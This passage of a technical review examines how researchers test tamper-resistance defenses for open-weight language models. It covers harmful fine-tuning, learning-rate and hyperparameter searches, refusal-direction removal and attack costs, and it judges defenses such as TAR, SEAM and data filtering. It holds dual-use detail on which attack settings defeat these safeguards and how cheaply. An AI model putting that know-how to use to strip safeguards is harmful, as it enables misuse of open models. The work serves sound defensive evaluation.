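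Step counts also leave out the effort of searching. Suppose that a share $p$ of the settings an attacker might choose would lead to success, and that the attacker picks settings at random. The chance that at least one of $N$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If $p$ is 5%, a single run will probably fail, but 40 runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. A defense that stops 19 out of 20 attacks is therefore not much use against someone who can make 40 attempts.

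### Training for longer

In the current version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues dropped the special attacks and ran one plain attack for a long time. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Zephyr-7B-β, Qwen3-8B, and the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker trained LoRA matrices on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, with no term to protect capability. The researchers ran this attack at three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended controls.

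They saved each model at 21 checkpoints, close together at the start and further apart later. At each checkpoint, they used StrongREJECT to score the model's replies to 1,000 held-out harmful requests and measured its capability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference: the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the control ended at 0.528. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

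The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker than it sounds, because it counts any rise, however small, and ignores capability. With VAA on Zephyr, harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defense lowered the model's starting capability from 0.664 to 0.425. The judge also scores how useful a reply is for the harmful request, so some of the low harmfulness may just reflect a weaker model.

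In other runs, harmfulness rose but capability fell. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then dropped back to 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing, so the attacker gained very little. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a modest loss for a defense that is meant to make the model collapse.

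The results only partly support Zloczower and colleagues' interpretation that the defenses erode, holding early on and failing as training continues. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. The defenses in those runs did little to delay the attack, and the two extra passes did not cause them to fail.

The learning-rate schedule makes the timing hard to judge. The rate climbed from zero over the first 337 steps, so at step 48 the attacker was still training at about a seventh of the full rate. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker planning a short run would raise the rate faster and might need far fewer steps.

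The researchers borrow a check from work on image classifiers by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which they double the length of an attack and see whether it does any better. The reasoning is that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. In these runs, though, the learning rate was below 30% of its peak for the last third of the training, so if the attack stopped improving there, the low learning rate may be the only reason.

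Each run used a single random seed, and every attack drew on the same dataset and objective. None of the six defenses works by removing information, so the study doesn't cover RepNoise. The researchers also used the 600 capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses, so the capability scores for those four aren't an independent check. Three passes is also a limited amount of training, and VAA might fail on Zephyr too if someone trained for longer.

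### Changing the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate more systematically when they compared SpecDef with earlier defenses. They took published models whose makers had tried to suppress biosecurity knowledge, trained all the weights on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, and tested the models on 255 others. They used the same stopping rules as in the SpecDef tests, with a limit of 510 steps. The table shows how many steps each model took, averaged over three seeds, to get more than 60% of the test questions right.

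| Model | Score before attack | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28% | Not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
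| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached | 126 |

The full comparison covers nine defenses that developers apply after pretraining. At the lowest learning rate, seven of them were still short of 60% after 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, all nine failed within 66 steps on average. A researcher who had tried only the lowest rate could have wrongly reported that seven of the defenses were robust.

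Training for longer did not make up for a low learning rate. The learning rate summed over all steps is a crude measure of how far training could have moved the weights. With the paper's schedule, this sum was about three times as large for the failed 510-step attack on RepNoise as for the 40-step attack that succeeded at five times the learning rate. The likely reason is that $10^{-6}$ is about the lowest rate at which these models learn at all, so it is a poor setting for testing robustness.

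TAR did best of the nine defenses. At the highest rate, it took more than six times as many steps as the undefended model, but that was only 56 extra steps. This comparison slightly overstates the defenses' benefit, because the undefended model started closer to the target, at 48%.

The 60% threshold is higher than the undefended model's own score before training, so reaching it takes more than recovering what a defense removed. Training on questions from the same benchmark can teach a model both facts and how to answer questions in that format. This ambiguity matters less for ranking the defenses than for deciding whether any of them removed the knowledge.

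### The filtered model

The last row of the table seems to contradict the developers' results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text on dual-use biology from the training data. The stronger of their two filters discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, 126 steps were enough to overcome this resistance.

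The two groups measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific documents, then used a stricter multiple-choice test and a cloze test to check whether the model had learned the subject. A cloze test measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer without being shown the options. Rosati and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on other questions of the same kind.

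At six questions per step, 126 steps cover 756 questions, less than one pass over the data. Those questions seem unlikely to have taught the model knowledge that 300 million tokens of scientific text did not. The model probably got better at multiple-choice tests instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when attacks on the model's activations raised its multiple-choice score but not its cloze score. The filtered model also scored 41% before any attack, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, which fits this explanation.

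The 60% threshold is also a problem. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models scored about 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, so even the unfiltered model could not reach 60%. A fairer measure would be how long the filtered model takes to match the unfiltered one under the same attack.

None of this makes 10,000 steps a safe figure. The developers ran long attacks on their models but tried few settings. They used one learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$, in two full-parameter and two LoRA runs. An attacker also may not need to train the knowledge into the model, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied this way.

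### Searching over attacks and settings

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. It ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. Two of the attacks fine-tune on harmless text. Six fine-tune on harmful examples: one updates all the weights, one uses LoRA, one uses examples in French, and three use different kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds the same framing to every example. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes numerical inputs that replace part of the prompt.

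For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using the results so far to choose the next settings. It could vary the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 and the length of training from 16 to 1,024 steps, along with the schedule, the prompt format and the rank of the LoRA matrices. The researchers then took the most harmful result that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

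Every model had at least one attack that took it above 0.74 on StrongREJECT within the capability limit. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

In these results, more ingenious training data raised the average score by only 0.02 or 0.03 once the search had tuned the settings. The most effective attack, a form of jailbreak-tuning that presents harmful answers as educational, came first on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and plain LoRA 0.81. However, 16 of the 21 models had no special defense, and the set included neither SEAM nor SpecDef, the defenses most likely to require an attack designed for them.

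In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, letting the search choose among more optimizers did not improve the results. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 lifted the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.7. Larger models were no harder to attack. A 30-trial search with 64 examples scored 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Among the published defenses, only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The capability limit is relative to each model's starting point, so an attacked TAR model could score around 16% and still count as a success for the attacker. TAR did make attacks less reliable. After the malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the control, so an attacker would have to search harder for an attack that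 works.

Hossain and colleagues also tested defenses tuned against a weak attack. They limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched for the settings of Booster and a version of TAR that resisted it best. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses. The same defense can therefore appear effective or ineffective depending on the attack budget. The weak attack used both fewer steps and a smaller share of harmful data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

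An attacker may not need to run a full search over attack configurations. Kuo and colleagues studied this for abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations without fine-tuning. Twenty randomly chosen configurations achieved about two-thirds of the full search's success rate, both for models with 1 billion parameters and for models with 8 billion. The proportion could be different for fine-tuning, which has more settings to get right.

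### Measuring the whole run

Most evaluations compare a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses how long the defense lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their alternative is the tamper resistance integral,

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt ,$$

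where safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the run.

There is good reason to follow the whole run, since an attacker can keep whichever checkpoint suits them best. VAA on Qwen3, for example, reached a peak harmfulness of 0.363 but ended at 0.241.

The integral itself is less convincing because it gives a higher score to a model that stays capable throughout the attack. A self-destruction defense is supposed to make capability collapse once harmful training starts, so a defense that did this perfectly would score close to zero even though the attacker would get nothing.

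Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models under four attacks of 500 steps each. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tamper defense, had the highest score, 0.358. A version of Llama 3 defended with latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations during training, scored 0.321, and the undefended comparison model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.316. That 0.005 gap means very little, because halving the batch size changed the comparison model's score by 0.022, each benchmark had only 100 questions, and Llama 3.1 is a later release than the defended model.

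TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. TAR's average safety of 0.917 implies that it answered about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably failed to give answers in a form the scoring program could read. This fits a finding by Hossain and colleagues that it left out the answer letter in 22% of its responses.

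The tests also used a single learning rate and checked each model only every 100 steps. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, all nine post-training defenses had failed by step 100 at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and above. Those attacks used different data, so the timing may differ here, but more frequent checks early in training would be more informative.

### Steps, hours and dollars

Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a review of the field, reports that outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the review.

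A rough calculation agrees about the money. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues processed at most 14 million tokens, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it needed about

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.4\times10^{7})\approx7\times10^{17}$$

operations. The table assumes one data-center chip that sustains $3\times10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for \$3 an hour.

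| Attack | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 3,375 steps, as in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues | About 40 minutes | \$2 |
| A search of 40 such runs | About a day | \$75 |
| 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, as in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues | About 12 hours | \$35 |

More chips would shorten these times without changing the cost much. A model ten times as large would cost roughly ten times as much to attack, which many individuals could still afford. The attacks also cost far less than pretraining. The longest attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model.

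Counting training steps is convenient but leaves out anything an attacker does before training starts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) therefore defines a guarantee of resistance relative to a stated attack, including its optimizer and step-size rule, and requires a separate account of the effort spent on any preparation. For example, merging SpecDef's inserted layers takes no training steps.

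Data may be a more serious obstacle than compute, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how serious. It is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals, since public datasets contain thousands of suitable examples. Teaching a filtered model a technical field is harder. The scientific literature is mostly available, but the attacker has to know which parts matter, and that takes some of the expertise they wanted from the model.

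## What counts as a sufficiently strong adaptive attack

When a low-effort attack breaks a defense, the result needs little interpretation. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a strong defense and a weak attack can produce the same numbers. Researchers who test image classifiers and chatbots have struggled with this problem for years, and much of their advice also applies to harmful fine-tuning.

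### One success against many failures

A claim of robustness covers a set $\mathcal A$ of attacks and an attack budget $B$. It holds if, for every attack $a$ in $\mathcal A$ that costs at most $B$,

$$\mathcal L_h(a(\theta_{\text{def}}))>\tau_h\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal L_c(a(\theta_{\text{def}}))>\tau_c .$$

A single attack within the set and the budget refutes the claim if it produces a model that is both harmful and capable. If an attack fails, the claim could still be false. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Testing a new defense against an attack that broke an earlier one is therefore only a basic check.

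Because of this asymmetry, a test that supports a claim has to meet more conditions than one that refutes it.

| Criterion | To refute a claim | To support a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the defense | Not needed | Needed |
| Attack aimed at the stated mechanism | Not needed | Needed, alongside other attacks |
| Joint success condition | Needed | Needed |
| Undefended control | Shows whether any benefit remains | Needed |
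| Fixed attack with the same budget | Shows whether the adaptation mattered | Useful |
| Tuning effort comparable to the defender's | Not needed | Needed |
| Testing by outsiders | Not needed | Highly desirable |

The long, plain fine-tuning runs by Zloczower and colleagues made no use of how each defense worked, but any that produced a harmful and capable model still count as evidence against the defense. If those runs had failed, they would have been little evidence of how the defense would hold up against an attacker who had read the papers.

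### Knowing the defense and aiming at it

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) starts from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A secret inside released weights fails the first condition, because the defender can't replace it in copies people have already downloaded.

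Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a defense can help an attacker. They attacked MELON, a defense against prompt injection, which is when an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information. The first result already showed that the defense was weak, but a tester who stopped there would still have overestimated its protection.

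Knowledge of a defense is most useful when it leads to an attack on the component that provides the protection. The longer warm-up that defeated TAR came from studying why earlier attacks had failed. But attacks of this kind can also fail. The reversal attack on SEAM targeted its cosine term and failed, while weight orthogonalization succeeded without targeting that term. An evaluation should therefore include several attacks, one of them on the defense's stated mechanism.

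The loss that an adaptive attack optimizes must also match the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One image defense they studied used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Its developers had tested it with an adaptive attack that raised the scores of the detectors for all the incorrect classes, although fooling one would have been enough. With a better loss, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected the defense to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

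Minimizing harmful loss alone has the same flaw against a self-destruction defense, because a ruined model can still have a low harmful loss. The attacker should therefore include the joint success condition in the objective, or at least apply it when choosing a checkpoint, as well as in the final score.

It is unclear how much of this work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues say a person must always design adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts them. Its search program assembled attacks from reusable components. On ten of the 24 image defenses tested, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best existing automated tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Such a program can combine known techniques in new ways, but it can't be expected to find techniques it wasn't given.

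### What the controls have to control for

If an attack also fails on the undefended control, its failure on the defended model is uninformative. Carlini and colleagues suggest a second control that removes only the protective component and keeps every other change. For TAR, this would be a model trained on the same data with the same retain loss but without the simulated attacks. Comparing this control with the TAR model would help separate resistance to tampering from general damage caused by the rest of the training. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying any new attack on a defense already known to be broken, to check that the attack works.

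Running an identical attack on both models may still give an unfair comparison. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* demonstrates this with the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. A transformer's attention layers multiply "query" values by "key" values. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves these products, and therefore the model's answers, unchanged, but it affects training. Under plain gradient descent, the rescaling has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $\alpha^{-2}$ for the query weights and $\alpha^2$ for the key weights. With $\alpha=8$, the key weights effectively learn 64 times as fast.

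The researchers trained both models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds.

| Model | Scale $\alpha$ | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its apparent advantage on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it look as resistant as the filtered one. The paper's conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering goes too far. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one on held-out questions, and the comparison pairs a filtered model at a favorable scale with an unfiltered model at its original scale. Some of the gain may also come from better test-taking. But the experiment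 does show that a tester should look for the best attack on each model separately and compare the results.

A fixed attack with the same budget shows only whether an adaptive attack succeeded because of its adaptation, which the SideStepper tests did not establish. This matters to a defender deciding what to repair, though not to an attacker.

### Effort, stopping and outside testers

Developers usually try many settings before they settle on a defense. If they then attack it with default settings, the comparison favors the defense, because those defaults were chosen for other models. Hossain and colleagues made the comparison fairer by searching over settings for both the attack and the defense. Matching the defender's effort is still only a minimum, since a real attacker may try harder than the developers did.

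It also matters whether an attack was designed before or after the defense was finished. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their test set after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is good practice while building a defense, but an attack that influenced the design is no longer an independent test of the finished defense. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to held-out test data. The attacker designs it after the defense is complete, and any later change to the defense requires a new attack.

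No test can cover every attack, so testers have to stop somewhere. In the case above, Tramèr and colleagues give three reasons for stopping at 11% accuracy. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defense was simple, with no sign that it obscured useful gradients. Their own attack was also simple enough that a programming error was unlikely. These reasons let a reader judge how likely a much better attack is, though they don't prove that 11% is the true figure.

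The main argument for outside testers is their record. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen image defenses, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests by their developers. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve chatbot defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Developers can also break their own work, as the SpecDef researchers did with layer injection. The designer of a new defense is often best placed to find its weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues note, but usually hopes not to find any.

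Outsiders need the actual model and code to test a defense properly. When Athalye and colleagues tested image defenses in 2018, reimplementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. A faulty reimplementation can also make a good defense look bad, as may have happened with SDD.

### What does not carry over from inputs to weights

Image attacks are limited in how far they may change the image. Attacks on weights have no equivalent limit, so the capability requirement and the attack budget have to constrain them instead.

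Several standard checks for image attacks are also unreliable for harmful fine-tuning. For example, Carlini and colleagues treat an attack as faulty if a larger budget makes it less successful, but the success of harmful fine-tuning can peak and then fall with more training, as it did with VAA on Qwen3. The check becomes reliable again if the tester keeps the best checkpoint so far and uses the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs.

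For images, an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, and the reverse suggests that the defense is hiding its gradients. With language models, the reverse can happen without any defense. In one comparison by Kuo and colleagues, editing out refusals succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to an undefended Llama model, while fine-tuning succeeded on 77%. The edit, which doesn't use gradients, exploits something researchers know about how refusals work.

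Small sample sizes are a more practical problem. A test on 1,000 images gives 1,000 separate outcomes, but a fine-tuning run produces one model and so counts as one outcome, however many questions the tester asks it. Most studies can include only a few runs per setting.

Human attackers may also matter less for testing fine-tuning defenses than for testing chatbot defenses. Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. This compares many people with one program, but it fits the wider experience that people are good at attacking chatbots. Automated search is less effective on text partly because text is made of separate words, so gradients are a poor guide to the next change. Gradient descent works well on weights because they are continuous,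 so automated search should be a more demanding test of a fine-tuning defense than of a chatbot defense. However, someone still has to think of attacks like merging SpecDef's layers.

Finally, a defense in released weights has to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of at the time of release, because the developer can't update it in response to a new attack, as the operator of a chatbot can.

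### Average and worst case

The early version of the TAR paper reported the average result over 28 "adversaries". Qi and colleagues found that, for the biosecurity model, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers and similar settings. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, the method that largely broke the defense.

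The worst result matters most for a security claim. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model's score at 30% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which looks like a successful defense, but an attacker who knows which two work gets 65%. The average describes an attacker who picks at random from the developers' list. It also depends on how many versions of each attack the developers included, so adding ten more variants of the failed attacks would lower it without making anyone safer. Averaging within each family of attacks first would reduce this second problem.

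Random variation between runs raises the same issue. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is

$$1-0.7^5\approx0.83 .$$

Suppose 30% of runs succeed, and a successful run gives a harmfulness score of 0.7 and a failed one 0.1. The average over all runs is 0.28, but the best of five averages about 0.60. An attacker can keep only the best model if they can identify it, which is easy for refusals because a few test questions are enough.

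By the same calculation, a few failures are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. A tester who runs this attack five times will see no success in 17% of cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%, and five straight failures rule out only rates above about 45%. Ruling out a rate of 30% takes nine straight failures, and ruling out 5% takes 59.

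For images, Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. go further and recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Kuo et al. scored their refusal edits similarly, counting a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited models answered it. By this measure, the edited SEAM models answered 73% of requests from BeaverTails, 96% from AdvBench and 93% from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. With one edit chosen in advance on separate prompts, the rates were 58%, 84% and 8%. With five edits chosen in advance, the HarmBench rate was 90%.

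The right measure of an attack's success depends on the attacker. Someone who wants abusive text can query many models and pick a reply. But an attacker who needs technical instructions may get 96 different answers and lack the expertise to recognize the correct one, so the best single model is a fairer measure in that case.

### Scope, and attacks that skip training

Qi and colleagues compare a defense to a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, but buyers still find it useful because it is specific.

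A comparable claim for a model might be that testers failed to raise its WMDP-Bio score above a given level while keeping its MMLU score within five points of the original. The testers would have the code and the paper, be free to change the weights in any way, and spend 100 hours of computing time on one chip, including failed runs. The analogy is imperfect because the 15 minutes matter only if the burglar may have to leave, whereas someone who downloads a model can work on it for as long as they like and start from a fresh copy after every mistake.

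An attack outside a defense's stated scope doesn't refute the defense's claim, as Carlini and colleagues insist, though they add that such an attack can still show that the defense has limited practical value. Stating the scope also makes the claim falsifiable, because it makes clear what results would count against it.

But the exclusions should reflect something a real attacker can't or won't do. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected component because, they argue, these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They assume that the provider has hardened the component, for example by encrypting it or entangling it with the rest of the model. Without effective hardening, deleting a gate that doesn't affect the model's answers should take very little effort. The scheme's security therefore depends on the hardening, which is what an attacker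 would test.

Attacks that involve no gradient training show how much the range of attacks tested can matter. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that two such methods raised attack success rates against models defended with TAR or SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. One method edits the model's weights to remove refusals, and the other makes the model continue from a compliant opening. The starting rate was not below 10% on every test, since the TAR-defended model answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

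On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing refusals worked on 85% to 97% of requests without a defense and on 73% to 96% with SEAM, so SEAM offered little protection. TAR did better, with the attack working on 26% to 62% of requests, although its HarmBench figure is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another. A single edit chosen in advance changed MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points, so capability hardly suffered. Before the edit, the model defended with TAR scored only 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

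*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that similar methods produced large increases in harmful replies. It tested three models, including one with a self-destruction defense and one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. It recommends testing prompts, internal activations and weights before any release.

Whether the results of Kuo and colleagues refute the claims made for TAR depends on how one reads its threat model. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any direct change to the weights, which includes editing out refusals, but they also say they consider only fine-tuning. If the claims cover only fine-tuning, the results do not refute them, but an attacker who wants harmful answers has no reason to prefer fine-tuning over other methods.

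A defense claim limited to fine-tuning is more useful when the attacker needs knowledge that the model lacks. Editing out refusals can expose only knowledge the model already has, so adding knowledge still requires training or reference documents. Kuo and colleagues retrained both defenses to preserve refusals, so their results provide little evidence about the version of TAR that suppresses biosecurity knowledge. A useful further test would remove refusals first and then fine-tune the edited model on new material.

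Kuo and colleagues also built a defense that simulates the refusal edit during training. On the Llama model, it cut the success of that edit from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning as effective as before, at 77%. Combining it with TAR brought success to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. Protection against one kind of attack evidently does not always extend to another, so a claim of protection should cover only the kinds tested.

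### Raising the attacker's costs

A defender might object that this standard is impossible to meet, because an attacker with unlimited resources can defeat any safeguard, if only by training a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any protection, and that the realistic aim is to make this burdensome enough. A defense that stops most attackers does some good even if experts can beat it.

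Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept security based on computational difficulty only if breaking it is beyond current technology, so a defense that a cluster of chips can overcome in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

That standard makes sense for chatbots, where an attacker can change only the input and a good defense might in principle withstand every input. With open weights, every defense would fail it, whether the defense added five minutes of work for the attacker or five months. The objection is therefore right that the amount of added work matters, but defenders still have to measure it. A claim that a defense "raises the cost of misuse" is no more testable than a claim that it is "robust" unless it includes a figure.

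Carlini and colleagues faced a similar problem with image attacks that have no distance limit. Such attacks always succeed eventually, so they recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed instead of how often it worked. For weights, the natural equivalent is the expected cost of the cheapest successful attack:

$$C(\theta)=\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\left[C_{\text{prep}}(a)+\frac{C_{\text{run}}(a,\theta)}{p(a,\theta)}\right].$$

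Here $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the cost of designing and preparing the attack, $C_{\text{run}}$ is the cost of one run, and $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Dividing by $p$ accounts for failed runs, since an attacker needs $1/p$ independent runs on average to succeed once. Testers should report $C(\theta_{\text{def}})$ alongside the same figure for the undefended control.

Suppose a \$2 run always works on the control, while the defended model needs a \$4 run that works 30% of the time. Ignoring preparation, the expected cost of a successful attack is \$2 on the control and about \$13 on the defended model. The defense has made the attack nearly seven times as expensive, but almost anyone can still afford it. A ratio without the absolute figures can mislead badly, as TAR's sixfold increase in steps did in the learning-rate comparison.

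The report should list the cost of preparation separately. If designing the attack takes an engineer a day, at \$500, the first attacker pays about \$513. Once someone publishes the method, everyone else pays \$13, or nothing if the first attacker uploads the finished model. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

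Any measurement of the resources an attack needs is also only an upper limit, because testers can miss an attack that needs fewer. If they search harder for good attacks on the control than on the defended model, the ratio between the two measurements will overstate the defense's benefit. The criteria for a strong test therefore apply equally to claims about attackers' resources and claims of outright robustness.

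A defense can be useful without stopping a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues count a defense as progress even if it prevents only accidental loss of safeguards. Developers can test whether it does with ordinary datasets and typical settings, and can reasonably report an average over those runs.
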